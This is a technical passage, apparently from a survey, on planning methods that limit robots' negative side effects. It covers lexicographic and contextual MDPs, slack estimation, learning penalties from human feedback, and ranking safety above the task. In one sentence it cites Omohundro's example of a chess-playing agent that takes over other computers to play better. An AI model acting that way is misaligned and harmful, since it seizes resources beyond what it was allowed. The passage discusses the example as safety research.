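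| Demonstrations | A person performs the whole task a few times, and the robot compares each action with its own policy | $k$ where its own action differs, 0 where the two agree |
| Exploration | The robot tries actions in a simulator | The penalty that the simulator returns |

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein found in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (2020) that each source of data can mislead the robot in a different way. Random queries give the most accurate data, but few people could say whether a smear on the rug deserves a penalty of 5 or 6. The paper treats random queries as an ideal case.

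Approval feedback is only a yes or a no, so the robot can't tell how bad a harm is. Strict approval gives a smear and a broken vase the same penalty $k$, while lenient approval gives the smear no penalty. People may also find it hard to judge a single action, such as a push to the left on one square, without seeing where the robot is going.

Corrections mostly cover states the robot would visit, so they waste few questions. But someone has to watch the robot all the time, and the robot infers too much from each correction. Suppose the rug is straight ahead and the floor is clear on both sides. If the person tells the robot to turn left, it also records a penalty for turning right, even though that would do no harm to the rug. When every available action does harm, the person names the least harmful one, and the robot records that action as harmless.

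Demonstrations take less supervision. The robot uses the person's route as evidence about its own route rather than copying it. This evidence can be wrong too. If the person passes a table on the left and the robot's equally harmless route passes it on the right, the robot records penalties for its own route. It also learns nothing about places that the demonstrations never reach.

When exploring in a simulator, the robot either follows its fastest policy or takes a random action at each step. Saisubramanian and colleagues tested random-action rates of 0.1 (conservative), 0.5 (moderate) and 0.9 (radical). Exploration requires no supervision, but someone must write the penalties into the simulator and may get them wrong. Exploring in the real world would be simpler, but the robot would have to cause harm to learn about it.

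### How much slack the robot needs

Once the robot knows which actions do harm, it can calculate the smallest slack that would let it avoid the harm completely. It first solves the task as usual and notes the value $V_1^{*}(s_0)$ from the start state. It then disables every harmful action by setting its transition probabilities to zero:

$$\hat T(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if } (s,a) \text{ does no harm}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

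Next, it solves the task again with the remaining actions. If the new value is $\hat V_1^{*}(s_0)$, the estimated slack is

$$\delta=\left|V_1^{*}(s_0)-\hat V_1^{*}(s_0)\right|$$

A harmless policy can use only the remaining actions, so it can't do better on the task than $\hat V_1^{*}(s_0)$. This slack is just large enough to allow the best harmless policy, and any smaller slack would rule out all of them.

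In the example with three routes, the robot's fastest route takes 10 steps. Disabling the harmful actions leaves only route C, which takes 18 steps, so the estimated slack is $18-10=8$ steps. If route C also crossed a rug, no route would remain, and the algorithm would return an infinite slack. The owner would then have to choose a limit, because a robot with infinite slack could avoid the rug by never delivering the box.

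The estimate is the minimum when the limit applies to the whole plan. The strong bound in lexicographic value iteration limits the loss on each action, so it would still rule out route C at the fork.

Wrong feedback also makes the slack estimate wrong. If the robot learned from corrections that some harmless actions are harmful, the algorithm disables those too, so it may overestimate the slack needed or find no route. If the robot learned from lenient approval, mildly harmful actions stay available, and the estimated slack may be too small for the robot to avoid them.

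A more basic flaw is that the algorithm ignores how much harm each extra step prevents. Suppose a fourth route took 11 steps and had a penalty of 1. The algorithm would still return a slack of 8, and the robot would take route C, spending seven more steps to remove the last unit of penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues give a similar example, in which a slack of 50% of the task's value avoids all harm and a slack of 25% leaves an expected penalty of only 3. They accept that many users wouldn't want to double the slack to remove that penalty. Users can override the algorithm's estimate, and Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest that a future version could show users the results of several slacks to choose from.

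### Tests on box-pushing and driving

Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method in two simulated domains, with five problems in each, on 15-by-15 grids. In the first, the robot pushed a box to a goal as quickly as possible, and each action took one unit of time. Pushing the box over one type of surface did severe harm and carried a penalty of 10, while a second type carried a penalty of 5 and the rest carried none.

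In the second domain, a car drove to a goal at either of two speeds. Each move cost 2 at low speed and 1 at high speed. Driving through a puddle at high speed splashed water, which incurred a penalty of 10 if a pedestrian was near and 5 otherwise. The car could avoid these penalties by slowing down at puddles.

The experiments used a discount factor of 0.95 and averaged results over 100 trials of planning and execution. The baselines were an agent that knew all the penalties and one that received no feedback.

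When the agent could avoid the harm, corrections needed the fewest queries. Random queries and strict approval greatly reduced the penalty with 500 queries. Lenient approval did worse because the agent never learned about mild harm. Demonstrations worked better than no feedback, but they didn't always minimize the penalty, even when the agent was allowed more of them. One reason was that the demonstrated actions sometimes took more time than the slack allowed, so the agent couldn't use them.

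These were fairly easy learning problems. In the driving domain, the forest learned from three features: the car's speed, whether there was a puddle and whether a pedestrian was near. These have at most eight combinations, so 500 queries provide an average of more than 60 answers for each. A home with dozens of relevant features could need far more queries.

The three exploration rates gave similar results, and with each one the agent learned enough within a reasonable number of episodes. Saisubramanian and colleagues explain this by where the agent collected its data. In the driving domain, random queries and approval covered much more of the state space than exploration did, but exploration covered the area around the fastest route, where the agent most needed to know about harm.

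The experiments also included box-pushing problems in which every path to the goal did some harm. The slack algorithm gives no finite answer for these problems, so the slack was set at 15% of the expected task cost, because the algorithm's estimates for the other problems were usually within that range. Strict approval did worse here because it had taught the agent that both surfaces were equally bad, and the agent had to choose the less harmful one. Demonstrations did as well as the other sources, and exploration matched random queries.

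In a further test on problems with avoidable harm, Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the slack from 40% to 100% of the estimate. The agent had 7,000 queries for each kind of human feedback or 100 episodes of exploration. As the slack grew, the penalty tended to fall and the task cost hardly changed, and they conclude that the estimates are reasonable. However, if an estimate is at most 15% of the task cost, raising the slack from 40% to 100% of that estimate can add at most 9% to the task cost. The test therefore doesn't show how the method behaves when avoiding the last bit of harm requires a long detour.

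### Choosing what to ask

All of these results came from simulated feedback. Real users would have to provide that feedback themselves, and there is some evidence that they are willing to provide at least some of it. Saisubramanian, in *Challenges and Directions in Avoiding Negative Side Effects*, reports an online survey about a robot vacuum cleaner that sprays water on the wall and a self-driving car that brakes sharply or drives fast over potholes, with 183 valid responses for each. Respondents were generally willing to give feedback and to accept a limited loss of performance, such as a longer drive, but this does not show that they would answer 500 questions.

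The easiest questions to answer tend to provide the least information. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes yes-or-no ratings as quick and easy to give, but notes that a robot needs more of them. The best type of question also depends on the person. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), demonstrations are more informative than comparisons only when people choose very reliably. If a person gets tired, demonstrations may therefore be more useful at first and comparisons more useful later.

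In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) let the robot choose where to ask for feedback and what kind to use. As in the earlier method, the robot can ask for approval, corrections or demonstrations. It can also ask a person to rank two actions or say how severe a harm is, or it can track where the person is looking.

The robot groups states with similar features to decide which ones to ask about. After each round of questions, it compares the answers with its predictions. It then asks at least one question in every group, and more in the groups where its predictions were most wrong. For the box-pushing robot, bare floor might form one group and rug another. Once the robot correctly predicts that nobody minds a box on bare floor, it moves most of its questions to the rug.

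To decide how to ask, the robot chooses the format $f$ with the highest score:

$$f^{*}=\arg\max_{f}\left[\frac{\psi(f)}{\mathcal V_f\,C(f)}+\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{n_f+\epsilon}}\right]$$

Here $\psi(f)$ is the probability that the person will answer in that format, and $C(f)$ is the effort it takes. The information gain, $\mathcal V_f$, measures the gap between the answers and the robot's predictions after it has learned from them, so a small value means that the robot learned well and raises the score. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely used. In it, $t$ counts the rounds, $n_f$ counts the answers in that format, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero.

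Anand and Saisubramanian tested this in four simulated domains, again with penalties of 5 and 10. Corrections were again the best single format, and adding them to approval or ranking made those formats much more effective. The order of formats also mattered, but no order was always best. Demonstrations worked better before corrections when the robot was pushing a box, and after them when it was moving among vases it couldn't always avoid. Since designers can't easily know the right order in advance, these results support letting the robot choose as it learns.

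The adaptive method matched or beat the alternatives at reducing harm. The paper reports that it didn't substantially affect the task, but the figures suggest that it sometimes did. In box-pushing, the average task cost was 46.17, which is 16% more than the 39.82 for a robot that ignored side effects. The cost rose by 36% in the navigation domain, from 36.11 to 49.18, though with a large standard error, and by 75% in the vase domain, from 36 to 63. The robot added the task reward and the penalty with equal weights, so it had no slack setting to limit how much the task cost could rise. The adaptive method could still supply the penalty for a planner that has such a limit.

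The simulated feedback was also cleaner than real feedback would be. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that every answer is correct, and that the robot already knows how much effort each format takes and how likely the person is to respond. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also relies on simulated feedback. It trains a separate reward model on each of six types of feedback and then combines the models, which is another way to avoid depending on the biases of a single source.

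Two papers from 2026 instead try to make each question easier to answer well. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) studies robots that request a new demonstration because they are unsure about some feature. Its user study compares a plain request with one where the robot first shows what it would currently do and one where it explains which feature it is unsure about. The hypothesis was that people given the explanation would provide more useful demonstrations with less mental effort.

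Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, object that a new demonstration puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to convey that feature. Their robot instead asks the person to choose between options that differ on the uncertain feature, and it explains what to look at. In simulation, targeting the questions improved results by up to 30.8% over a standard method when the robot could ask only a few. In a user study, targeting and explanations each helped the robot recover what people wanted, and each made the other more effective. The box-pushing robot would ask its owner to choose between two routes that differ mainly in whether they cross the rug, and would tell the owner to look at the rug. To ask this, the robot must already have surface type as a feature.

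### Learning from one answer about a whole trip

Asking for one judgement on a whole trip, instead of one on every action, also reduces the work. But a judgement that something went wrong doesn't identify which action was at fault. Two recent methods address this problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent improves its policy by trial and error. Both limit harm and maximise the task reward within that limit, but a planner that ranks the task first could use similar labels to learn its penalty.

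In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), an evaluator labels a whole trajectory, or shorter segments of it, as unsafe if the agent was in an unsafe state at any point. The method gives every state and action in a segment that segment's label. Many of these labels are wrong, since most of an unsafe trip may have been harmless, but the errors should matter less as the data accumulate. If an action appears $g$ times in safe segments and $b$ times in unsafe ones, the estimated probability that it is safe is $g/(g+b)$. The agent treats the action as unsafe if this is below one half. Suppose the box-pushing robot goes through the same doorway on all ten of its trips and crosses the rug on seven. The doorway appears in seven unsafe trips and three safe ones, so its estimated probability of being safe is 0.3, and the robot wrongly learns to avoid it.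 The agent can't mistake an unsafe action for a safe one if the labels are correct and cover every state, because an unsafe action then never appears in a safe segment. The method therefore tends to make the agent too cautious, which could greatly reduce the robot's task reward.

Chirra and colleagues also reduce the number of trajectories the evaluator has to see. The agent asks only about trajectories with enough states that are new to the feedback data, so it asks less often as it learns. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries on average and worked better than other ways of choosing 2,000 queries. In seven of 11 benchmark tasks, the agent reached about 80% or more of the performance of the best run with known costs.

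How much labeling the method saves depends on the task. Chirra and colleagues needed a label for every state in the driving tasks and in those with small obstacles. An untrained driver did harm so often that an evaluator would have called every long segment unsafe, and the driver would have learned nothing from those labels. A script produced the labels from the true costs, so the only noise came from applying each segment's label to every state in it. The method wasn't tested with evaluators who change their minds.

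Chirra and colleagues also assume that the agent knows how much total cost is acceptable. Low, Gong and Kumar (2025), in *TraCeS*, remove this assumption. Their evaluator only says whether the agent has crossed an unknown limit by a certain point. If the answer is "not yet" after step 20 and "yes" after step 40, the agent crossed the limit somewhere between steps 21 and 40. A neural network estimates the probability that a trajectory $\tau$ of $T$ steps has stayed within the limit as a product of one factor per step:

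$$\hat P(\text{within the limit}\mid\tau)=\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\hat P_t^{\Delta},\qquad 0\le\hat P_t^{\Delta}\le1$$

A factor near 1 means the step added little risk, and a factor near 0 means it probably caused the violation. Steps that often appear in acceptable trajectories tend to get factors near 1 even when they also appear in unacceptable ones. The agent then looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping the probability of an acceptable trajectory at or above a chosen threshold, which was 0.9 in the experiments.

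Each factor can depend on the earlier part of the trip, because the network carries a summary of it from step to step. The method can therefore handle some harms that the 2022 method can't represent, such as the carpet that wears through after fifty crossings. Saisubramanian and colleagues' method requires a separate penalty for each action, so that the penalties can be added up. Low and colleagues' method requires only that later actions can't undo the harm, which would exclude a smear that the robot could wipe off before the owner came home.

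Low and colleagues report that their method learned to respect the hidden limit across 12 simulated tasks and needed far fewer labels than another method with equally little information. They also report that it tolerated moderate to high noise in the labels, and they ran a small study with human feedback. They caution that the learned factors are a signal for controlling the agent and don't necessarily recover the true cost of each step. An owner could use them to keep the robot's trips acceptable, but shouldn't use them to estimate how much each step damages the carpet.

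## Priorities that change with the state or the context

The planners described so far rank the objectives the same way wherever the agent is. That may suit a robot that pushes boxes in one room, but a car probably shouldn't use the same ranking on a motorway as outside a school. The lexicographic MDP of Wray and colleagues already lets the order of objectives depend on the state. They suggest that a factory might put quality first, with no slack, at critical stages of production. At less important stages, it might put cost first, with some slack to improve time and quality.

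### One order for each group of states

The model assigns each state to exactly one of the groups $S_1,\dots,S_\ell$. Each group has its own priority order for the same objectives. In the driving example, one group contains the states where the driver is attentive and the other contains those where the driver is tired. For an attentive driver, the planner minimises travel time first, with some slack for choosing roads where the car can drive itself. For a tired driver, it minimises the effort of manual driving first, with no slack.

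Lexicographic value iteration plans for one group of states at a time, using that group's priority order over the objectives. When an action leads to a state outside the group, the algorithm uses that state's value from the previous round, which stays fixed during the current round. After each round, the algorithm updates these fixed values and repeats the process until the values stop changing.

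The values always converge within a group, but they might not converge across groups, because a new policy in one group changes the values that the other groups rely on, which may change their policies too. Wray and colleagues therefore prove convergence only for the case where the group with the largest remaining error converges first and then stays fixed. They expect this when one group contains the goal, since the other groups' values depend on it.

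The driving model seems to meet the condition for another reason. In the model, an attentive driver can become tired but a tired driver can't recover, so the values of the tired states don't depend on those of the attentive states. If the driver could recover, the values of each group would depend on those of the other. The condition would then be hard to check in advance, because it concerns how the errors behave while the algorithm runs.

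Wray and colleagues also describe the final policy in terms of game theory. They treat each group $z$ as a player whose move is a choice of actions for all its states. The player's payoff comes from one of its objectives, $i$, at one of its states, $s_z$:

$$u_z=\min\big\{V_i^{\pi}(s_z),\ V_i^{\eta}(s_z)-\delta_i\big\}$$

$V_i^{\eta}$ is the value the algorithm computes for the objective, $V_i^{\pi}$ is the value the policy achieves, and $\delta_i$ is the slack. The payoff can't exceed the computed value minus the slack, and the bound on slack guarantees that the policy already achieves this much. No group can therefore raise its payoff by changing only its own actions, so the policy is a weak Nash equilibrium, meaning that other actions may do equally well.

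An equilibrium guarantees less than a single strict order does. Shakerinava and colleagues show that, under one strict order, some policy is optimal from every state. In an equilibrium, two groups might both do better if they changed their actions together.

### The driving experiments

In the driving experiments, each state included the previous and current intersections, whether the driver was tired and whether the car was driving itself. At each intersection, the planner chose a road and, where the road allowed it, whether to turn on self-driving. An attentive driver had a 0.1 probability of becoming tired at each transition. The fatigue cost was proportional to the time on the road when a tired driver was driving manually, and close to zero otherwise.

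On a map of streets north of Boston Common, the policy took a more direct route when the driver was attentive and a longer route on which the car drove itself when the driver was tired. This example is the main evidence that changing the order of priorities produces sensible behaviour. For the ten cities, Wray and colleagues report only computing times, not how much manual driving the tired drivers avoided or how much longer their trips took.

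### Contexts and a ranking of contexts

Rustagi and colleagues replace the groups with contexts. A context is a set of features of the state, outside the agent's control, that determines both the order of the objectives and their reward functions. In their example, a car prioritizes travel time on a highway and pedestrian safety in a busy urban area. In a construction zone, its priorities are, in order, avoiding uneven surfaces, protecting pedestrians and saving time.

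Their contextual lexicographic MDP adds a function $Z$ that gives the context of each state, and a ranking $\Omega$ of the contexts themselves. If a stretch of uneven road is both urban and a construction zone, $Z$ assigns it to the higher-ranked context. The ranking also determines which context has to give way when their policies conflict. The algorithm has four steps:

1. For each context, it computes a policy for all states as if that context applied everywhere, using lexicographic value iteration.
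2. It merges the policies by taking, in each state, the action from the policy for that state's context.
3. It checks whether the merged policy $\pi_G$ can reach the goal from every state.
4. If not, it finds the lowest-ranked context involved and replans that context and any below it, while keeping the actions of higher-ranked contexts fixed. If the problem remains, it also replans the next context up, and so on.

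The check gives a reward $R_e$ of 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. For every other state it then computes

$$V_r(s)=R_e(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T\big(s,\pi_G(s),s'\big)\,V_r(s')$$

A state with $V_r(s)=0$ has no path to the goal, and Rustagi and colleagues call this a conflict.

A conflict can arise in the box-pushing example. Suppose the robot has only two states apart from the goal: the edge of a rug and the open floor. From the edge, it can cross the rug to the goal or go back to the open floor, each in one step. From the open floor, it can go to the edge in one step or take a 10-step route around the rug to the goal. The rug context applies at the edge and ranks a clean rug above time, while the floor context applies on the open floor and reverses that order.

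| State | Rug context everywhere | Floor context everywhere | Merged policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of the rug | Go back | Cross the rug | Go back |
| Open floor | Go around | Go to the edge | Go to the edge |

Each context's own policy reaches the goal, but under the merged policy the robot moves back and forth forever. The open-floor policy moves the robot to the edge of the rug so that it can cross, but a different ranking applies at the edge and sends it back. The check detects the loop because $V_r(\text{edge})=\gamma V_r(\text{floor})$ and $V_r(\text{floor})=\gamma V_r(\text{edge})$, so both values must be zero.

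If the rug context ranks higher, the repair keeps the robot's action at the edge and replans its action on the open floor. Going to the edge now only leads back to the floor, so the quickest way to the goal is the 10-step route. The robot goes around the rug from either state, and the repair needs only one round.

### Does the repair always work?

Rustagi and colleagues assume that a conflict-free policy exists, meaning one with a non-zero chance of reaching the goal from every state. They claim that the repair will then find one, but a small change to the example shows that it doesn't always.

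Suppose someone is asleep beside the route around the rug, and the floor context now ranks quiet first, time second and a clean rug last. The merged policy produces the same loop, and the repair again replans the open floor. Going around would disturb the sleeper, while moving back and forth makes no noise. Quiet outranks time, so the planner keeps the loop. In the last round it replans both contexts, starting with the higher-ranked one, and gets the same result. Yet going back from the edge and then around the rug would be a conflict-free policy.

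They argue in their proof that replanning a lower-ranked context can't create a conflict in a higher-ranked one. But whether the robot can reach the goal from the edge depends on what it does after returning to the open floor. The loop is a Nash equilibrium in the sense of Wray and colleagues if each group's payoff comes from its top objective. Changing only the action at the edge would dirty the rug, and changing only the action on the floor would disturb the sleeper.

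The assumption therefore has to be stronger than the definition suggests. The lower-ranked contexts must still favour a path to the goal after the higher-ranked contexts have fixed their actions. Allowing enough slack on noise to cover one disturbance would solve the problem here, but the contextual model has no slack. Ranking the task first would also solve it, but would remove the protection the contexts were meant to provide. If disturbing the sleeper is unacceptable, the robot should stop and report that it has no acceptable route, but the algorithm returns the looping policy.

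### Inferring the context from an expert

The designer may not know which context each state belongs to. Rustagi and colleagues infer it from an expert's trajectories to the goal. If $\tau$ is the set of trajectories and $\vec r$ the vector of rewards in a state, the probability of context $c$ is

$$\Pr(c\mid s,\vec r,\tau)\propto\sum_{a}\Pr(\vec r\mid s,a,c)\,\Pr(a\mid s,c,\tau)\,\Pr(c\mid\tau)$$

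The first factor is 1 if the rewards match those of context $c$, and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the expert took action $a$ and the policy for context $c$ also recommends it. The third is the prior probability of $c$, which the method bases on how often $c$ appears among the contexts that could explain the expert's action. The method assigns each state its most probable context and breaks ties in favor of the higher-ranked one.

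Suppose the rewards are the same in both contexts of the first rug example. At the edge, the expert goes back, which matches only the rug policy, so the method correctly infers the rug context. On the open floor, an expert who knows about the rug goes around it. This also matches only the rug policy, because the floor policy, computed before the repair, leads to the edge. The method therefore wrongly assigns the rug context to the open floor, although the robot still takes the right route.

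For states that the expert never visited, the method uses a uniform prior and the contexts' own policies. Only the rewards can then distinguish the contexts, and if they don't, the state gets the highest-ranked context. The demonstrations provide no information about these states, even when the states closely resemble ones the expert visited. The random forest in the earlier work on learned penalties avoids this problem by generalising from features.

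### Tests in simulation and on a robot

Rustagi and colleagues tested the method in three simulated domains. In one, an underwater robot delivered samples while limiting coral damage and battery use. It prioritized protecting coral when carrying samples near it, saving battery power in eddy currents, and delivering samples elsewhere. In the other two, a taxi balanced travel time, self-driving roads and potholes, and a warehouse robot balanced delivery time, slippery tiles and corridors with workers.

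The table shows the percentage of conflicts and the percentage of trials that reached the goal, averaged over 100 trials in five instances of each domain. The adaptive weights come from a neural network that Yang and colleagues proposed in 2019. For learned contexts, the method had 10 simulated expert trajectories per problem.

| Method | Underwater: conflicts / goal | Warehouse: conflicts / goal | Taxi: conflicts / goal |
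|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 method, adapted to contexts | 40.4 / 39.2 | 34.2 / 28.3 | 13.1 / 88.7 |
| Adaptive weights | 28.7 / 62.4 | 11.2 / 94.1 | 4.2 / 98.6 |
| Contextual, no repair | 19.8 / 88.4 | 34.2 / 83.0 | 6.7 / 95.2 |
| Contextual, with repair | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 |
| Contextual, with repair and learned contexts | 0 / 97.2 | 0 / 96.4 | 0 / 62.8 |

When the contexts were known, the repair removed every conflict, so the failure in the sleeper example didn't occur in these tests. This is somewhat reassuring, because two of the three contexts in each domain ranked another objective above the task.

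Rustagi and colleagues also compared each method's score on its worst objective. The other baselines were a planner that considered only the task and two that applied the top context everywhere, one with a strict order and one with a weighted sum. Contextual planning with known contexts had the best worst-objective score in every domain, although some baselines beat it on individual objectives. This measure favors balance across objectives, whereas a strict order is meant to sacrifice lower-priority objectives when necessary. It also doesn't directly show whether the robot prioritized coral when near it.

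They then ran five trials of the warehouse task on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. On a scale where 1 is best, contextual planning with repair scored 0.90 for avoiding slippery tiles and 0.93 for avoiding workers. The adapted 2015 method scored 0.72 and 0.94, and the adaptive weights scored 0.43 and 0.83. Learned contexts gave 0.88 and 0.99. Without the repair, the robot never reached the goal and scored zero on both.

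The taxi with learned contexts reached the goal in only 62.8% of trials, even though its policies had no conflicts. Rustagi and colleagues explain that a conflict-free policy may still have less than a 100% chance of reaching the goal. This can only be true over a limited time, because in a model with finitely many states, an agent that always has some chance of reaching the goal will eventually get there. The failed trips probably ran out of time, which the check for conflicts can't detect because it treats a direct route the same as one that wanders for thousands of steps.

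### Objections to the 2015 model

Rustagi and colleagues raise four objections to the lexicographic MDP of 2015:

- It provides no principled way to divide the states into groups, especially when weather, road conditions and time of day all matter.
- The groups are hard-coded, which makes the model difficult to adapt when the contexts change.
- The rewards can't vary with the context.
- It has no way to resolve conflicts between groups, and no principled order in which to solve them.

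The objection about rewards is mostly about convenience. Rewards in the 2015 model already depend on the state, which determines the context, so a designer can make them context-specific. The objections about groups are stronger, but the newer model only partly addresses them. It makes the mapping explicit and handles overlaps, but someone still has to define and rank the contexts. Rustagi and colleagues acknowledge that these choices are often subjective and have ethical implications.

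The objection about conflicts is valid, but the test results may exaggerate the problem. The baseline was the researchers' own adaptation of the original algorithm, which plans for the contexts in descending order of rank. The original algorithm repeatedly passes values between groups, which would prevent the loop in the first rug example. Each round makes going to the edge less favorable, and with $\gamma=0.95$ the 10-step route becomes the better choice in the fourteenth round. In the example with the sleeper, the original algorithm would produce the same loop as the newer one.

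### Graphs of objectives

A ranking can also be too rigid because it forces every pair of objectives into an order. *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (Wray, 2019) sets out topological MDPs, which instead arrange the objectives in a directed acyclic graph. Each edge from one objective to another has its own slack, the amount of the first that the planner may give up to improve the second. A chain of objectives gives a lexicographic MDP, and several objectives that all point to one other objective give a constrained MDP. A designer can therefore require a home robot to protect both a rug and a sleeping person without deciding which matters more.

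*Multi-Objective Policy Gradients with Topological Constraints* tests its method on a real robot in a house, with three objectives in order of priority: monitoring one region, avoiding another and reaching a goal. With no slack, the robot favoured monitoring and incurred the penalty for entering the region it was meant to avoid. With a slack of 100 on monitoring, which allowed it to give up that much monitoring value for the other objectives, it went around that region. But the graph that orders the objectives is the same in every state, so it doesn't replace contexts, which let the order change between states.

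Wray and colleagues also mention conditional preference networks (CP-nets), which express preferences that depend on circumstances, such as "if the driver is tired, prefer the highway to the back road, other things being equal". A CP-net can represent a change of preference more directly than a graph of objectives. However, it doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than another, so it provides no slack and needs a separate model for uncertain outcomes.

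### When the agent misjudges the context

Mistakes about context can be very harmful under a strict order, because the wrong context can change which objective comes first. If the robot mistakes the edge of the rug for open floor, it will cross the rug no matter how large the penalty is. Choosing the most probable context also ignores how much harm a wrong choice would do. A robot that is 90% sure the surface is bare will act on the floor context, even if the rug would be impossible to replace. Breaking ties in favor of the highest-ranked context is cautious only if that context is the safest. In the taxi tests, the highest-ranked context was the one for self-driving roads.

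A planner could instead track the probability of each context. The partially observable model of Wray and Zilberstein does this for the driver's tiredness, but it ranks the objectives in a fixed order, so the probabilities affect only the route.

Another option is to identify the context before starting the task, as Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026) propose in *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*. In their model, one unknown context applies to the whole environment. Robots can learn about it at certain landmarks, sometimes only by working together, for example by forming a ring around a crevice to measure the currents. They share a record of which contexts are still possible. The planner first sends them to the landmarks that are expected to rule out the most contexts. When only one context is left, it plans collision-free routes using that context's priority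 order.

In simulations with five robots and three possible contexts, this method identified the context within 20 steps in the underwater and warehouse domains, while two other methods took 60 to 80 steps. In a test with five real robots, planning took less than 6 seconds in total, compared with 40 to 120 seconds for other combinations of algorithms.

These results show that the robots can identify the context quickly, but not what happens if they identify the wrong one. The model assumes that no observation rules out the true context, so the robots can't settle on a wrong one. Rustagi and colleagues leave noisy observations to future work. Searching for the context is also risky because, in the experiments, the robots travelled to the landmarks using a standard planner that avoids collisions but doesn't rank the objectives. A team sent to find out whether an area contains coral could therefore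 damage the coral on the way.

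## Safety comes first: side effects ranked above the task

When the task ranks above side effects, the owner limits how much time the robot can lose, but not how much harm it can do. Saisubramanian and colleagues rank the task first but accept that the order may have to change when side effects are safety-critical.

The argument for ranking side effects above the task is that people can recover from some mistakes and not from others. If a robot wastes ten minutes, its owner loses only that time and can adjust it, but no number of fast deliveries undoes the injury if it knocks someone down the stairs. Any fixed exchange rate between speed and injury would let enough fast deliveries make up for an injury, and ranking safety first rules out that trade.

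Ranking safety above the task also makes mistakes in the task reward less dangerous. *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2021) repeats Omohundro's example of an agent whose only goal is to win chess games, and which might take over other computers to play slightly better. If safety comes first and the takeover carries a penalty, no improvement in the agent's chess can outweigh that penalty. If the designer forgot to include the penalty, ranking safety first does not prevent the takeover.

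A strict order is also more practical here than in the task-first case, where exact ties are rare. When many policies do no harm at all, they tie on safety, and the robot can choose the fastest of them. A strict order becomes less practical when every policy carries some risk, because exact ties are then rare again.

### Three rules for the same three routes

The robot at the fork can take route A (10 steps, penalty 20), route B (14 steps, penalty 12) or route C (18 steps, no penalty). A planner can put safety first by ranking it strictly above the task, by counting it only up to a threshold, or by capping the expected penalty in a constrained MDP. With the threshold and the cap both set at 12, the rules give these results:

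| Rule | Best single route | Best policy if the robot may randomise | If every route has a penalty above 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | C | C | Least harmful route |
| Threshold | B | A on 60% of trips, C on 40% | Least harmful route |
| Cap | B | A on 60% of trips, C on 40% | No solution |

Under strict priority, the robot would take route C even if it took 18,000 steps. It would also reject a route with 11 steps and a penalty of 1.

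The threshold comes from Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári (1998), in *Multi-criteria Reinforcement Learning*. They describe a hungry donkey standing between two plates of food. If it goes to eat from one plate, someone may steal the food from the other. Their compromise is to count food only up to the amount that the donkey needs to survive, and then to minimise thefts. The robot can treat safety in the same way by replacing the value of each policy with

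$$\hat V_2^{\pi}=\min\{V_2^{\pi},\,-12\}$$

Route A scores −20, while B and C both score −12. The planner breaks the tie in favour of B, which is faster.

The cap also excludes route A and allows the other two. If the robot may randomise between routes, both rules select a mix of A and C, which has an expected penalty of exactly 12 and averages 13.2 steps, slightly fewer than route B. But under this mix the robot drags the box across the rug on six trips out of ten, so a limit on the expected penalty would be a weak safeguard against injuries.

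The two rules differ when no route can meet the limit. Suppose furniture blocks routes B and C, and the only alternative to A has a penalty of 15. The constrained problem has no solution, but the threshold planner takes the route with a penalty of 15 because it prefers the lower penalty when every route exceeds the limit.

But the threshold makes the planning equations harder. Gábor and colleagues had no natural Bellman equation for the clipped total, so they clip the value at every step, which can underestimate a policy. For example, if the donkey needs 10 units of food and an action leads with equal probability to a place with 5 units or a place with 20, it can expect 12.5 units without discounting, which is enough. If the planner clips the 20 to 10 before averaging, the result is only 7.5 and the policy appears to fail. Any policy that passes this stricter test is good enough, but Gábor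 and colleagues warn that the method may miss the best ones. Their argument also requires nonnegative rewards, so a designer would have to rewrite the side-effect penalty as a reward for avoiding harm.

### Strict priority with known probabilities

If the transition probabilities are known exactly, a planner can apply strict priority in two stages. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Frozen Lake, a grid of slippery ice with holes that a robot can't climb out of. When the robot tries to move right, it does so with probability 0.8 and slides up or down with probability 0.1 each. The first objective is to maximise the probability of reaching the target, which means avoiding the holes where possible. The second is to minimise the number of steps in successful runs.

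Storm, a widely used program for checking probabilistic models, can optimise the first objective alone. On one grid, its policy took 345 steps on average. The first objective doesn't penalise extra steps, so the robot may wander over ice that has no holes. Adding the second objective cut the average to 34 steps without reducing safety or the probability of success.

Let $p^{*}(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching the target from state $s$. The planner keeps only the actions that preserve this probability:

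$$p^{*}(s)=\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,p^{*}(s')$$

It then minimises the number of steps using those actions. Pushing against a wall may preserve the best chance of success but never gets the robot anywhere. Busatto-Gaston and colleagues prove that their second-stage objective excludes policies that get stuck this way. They prove a similar result for an agent that first maximises its probability of staying in a safe set of states and then maximises its average reward on safe runs. Both problems can be solved in polynomial time with only two calls to existing software.

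These proofs assume a finite model with correct probabilities. If the ice is more slippery on one side of the lake than the model predicts, the first stage may discard the safest action. A tolerance like the one in Zhang and colleagues' solver would make the first stage less sensitive to small errors.

### Learning to put safety first

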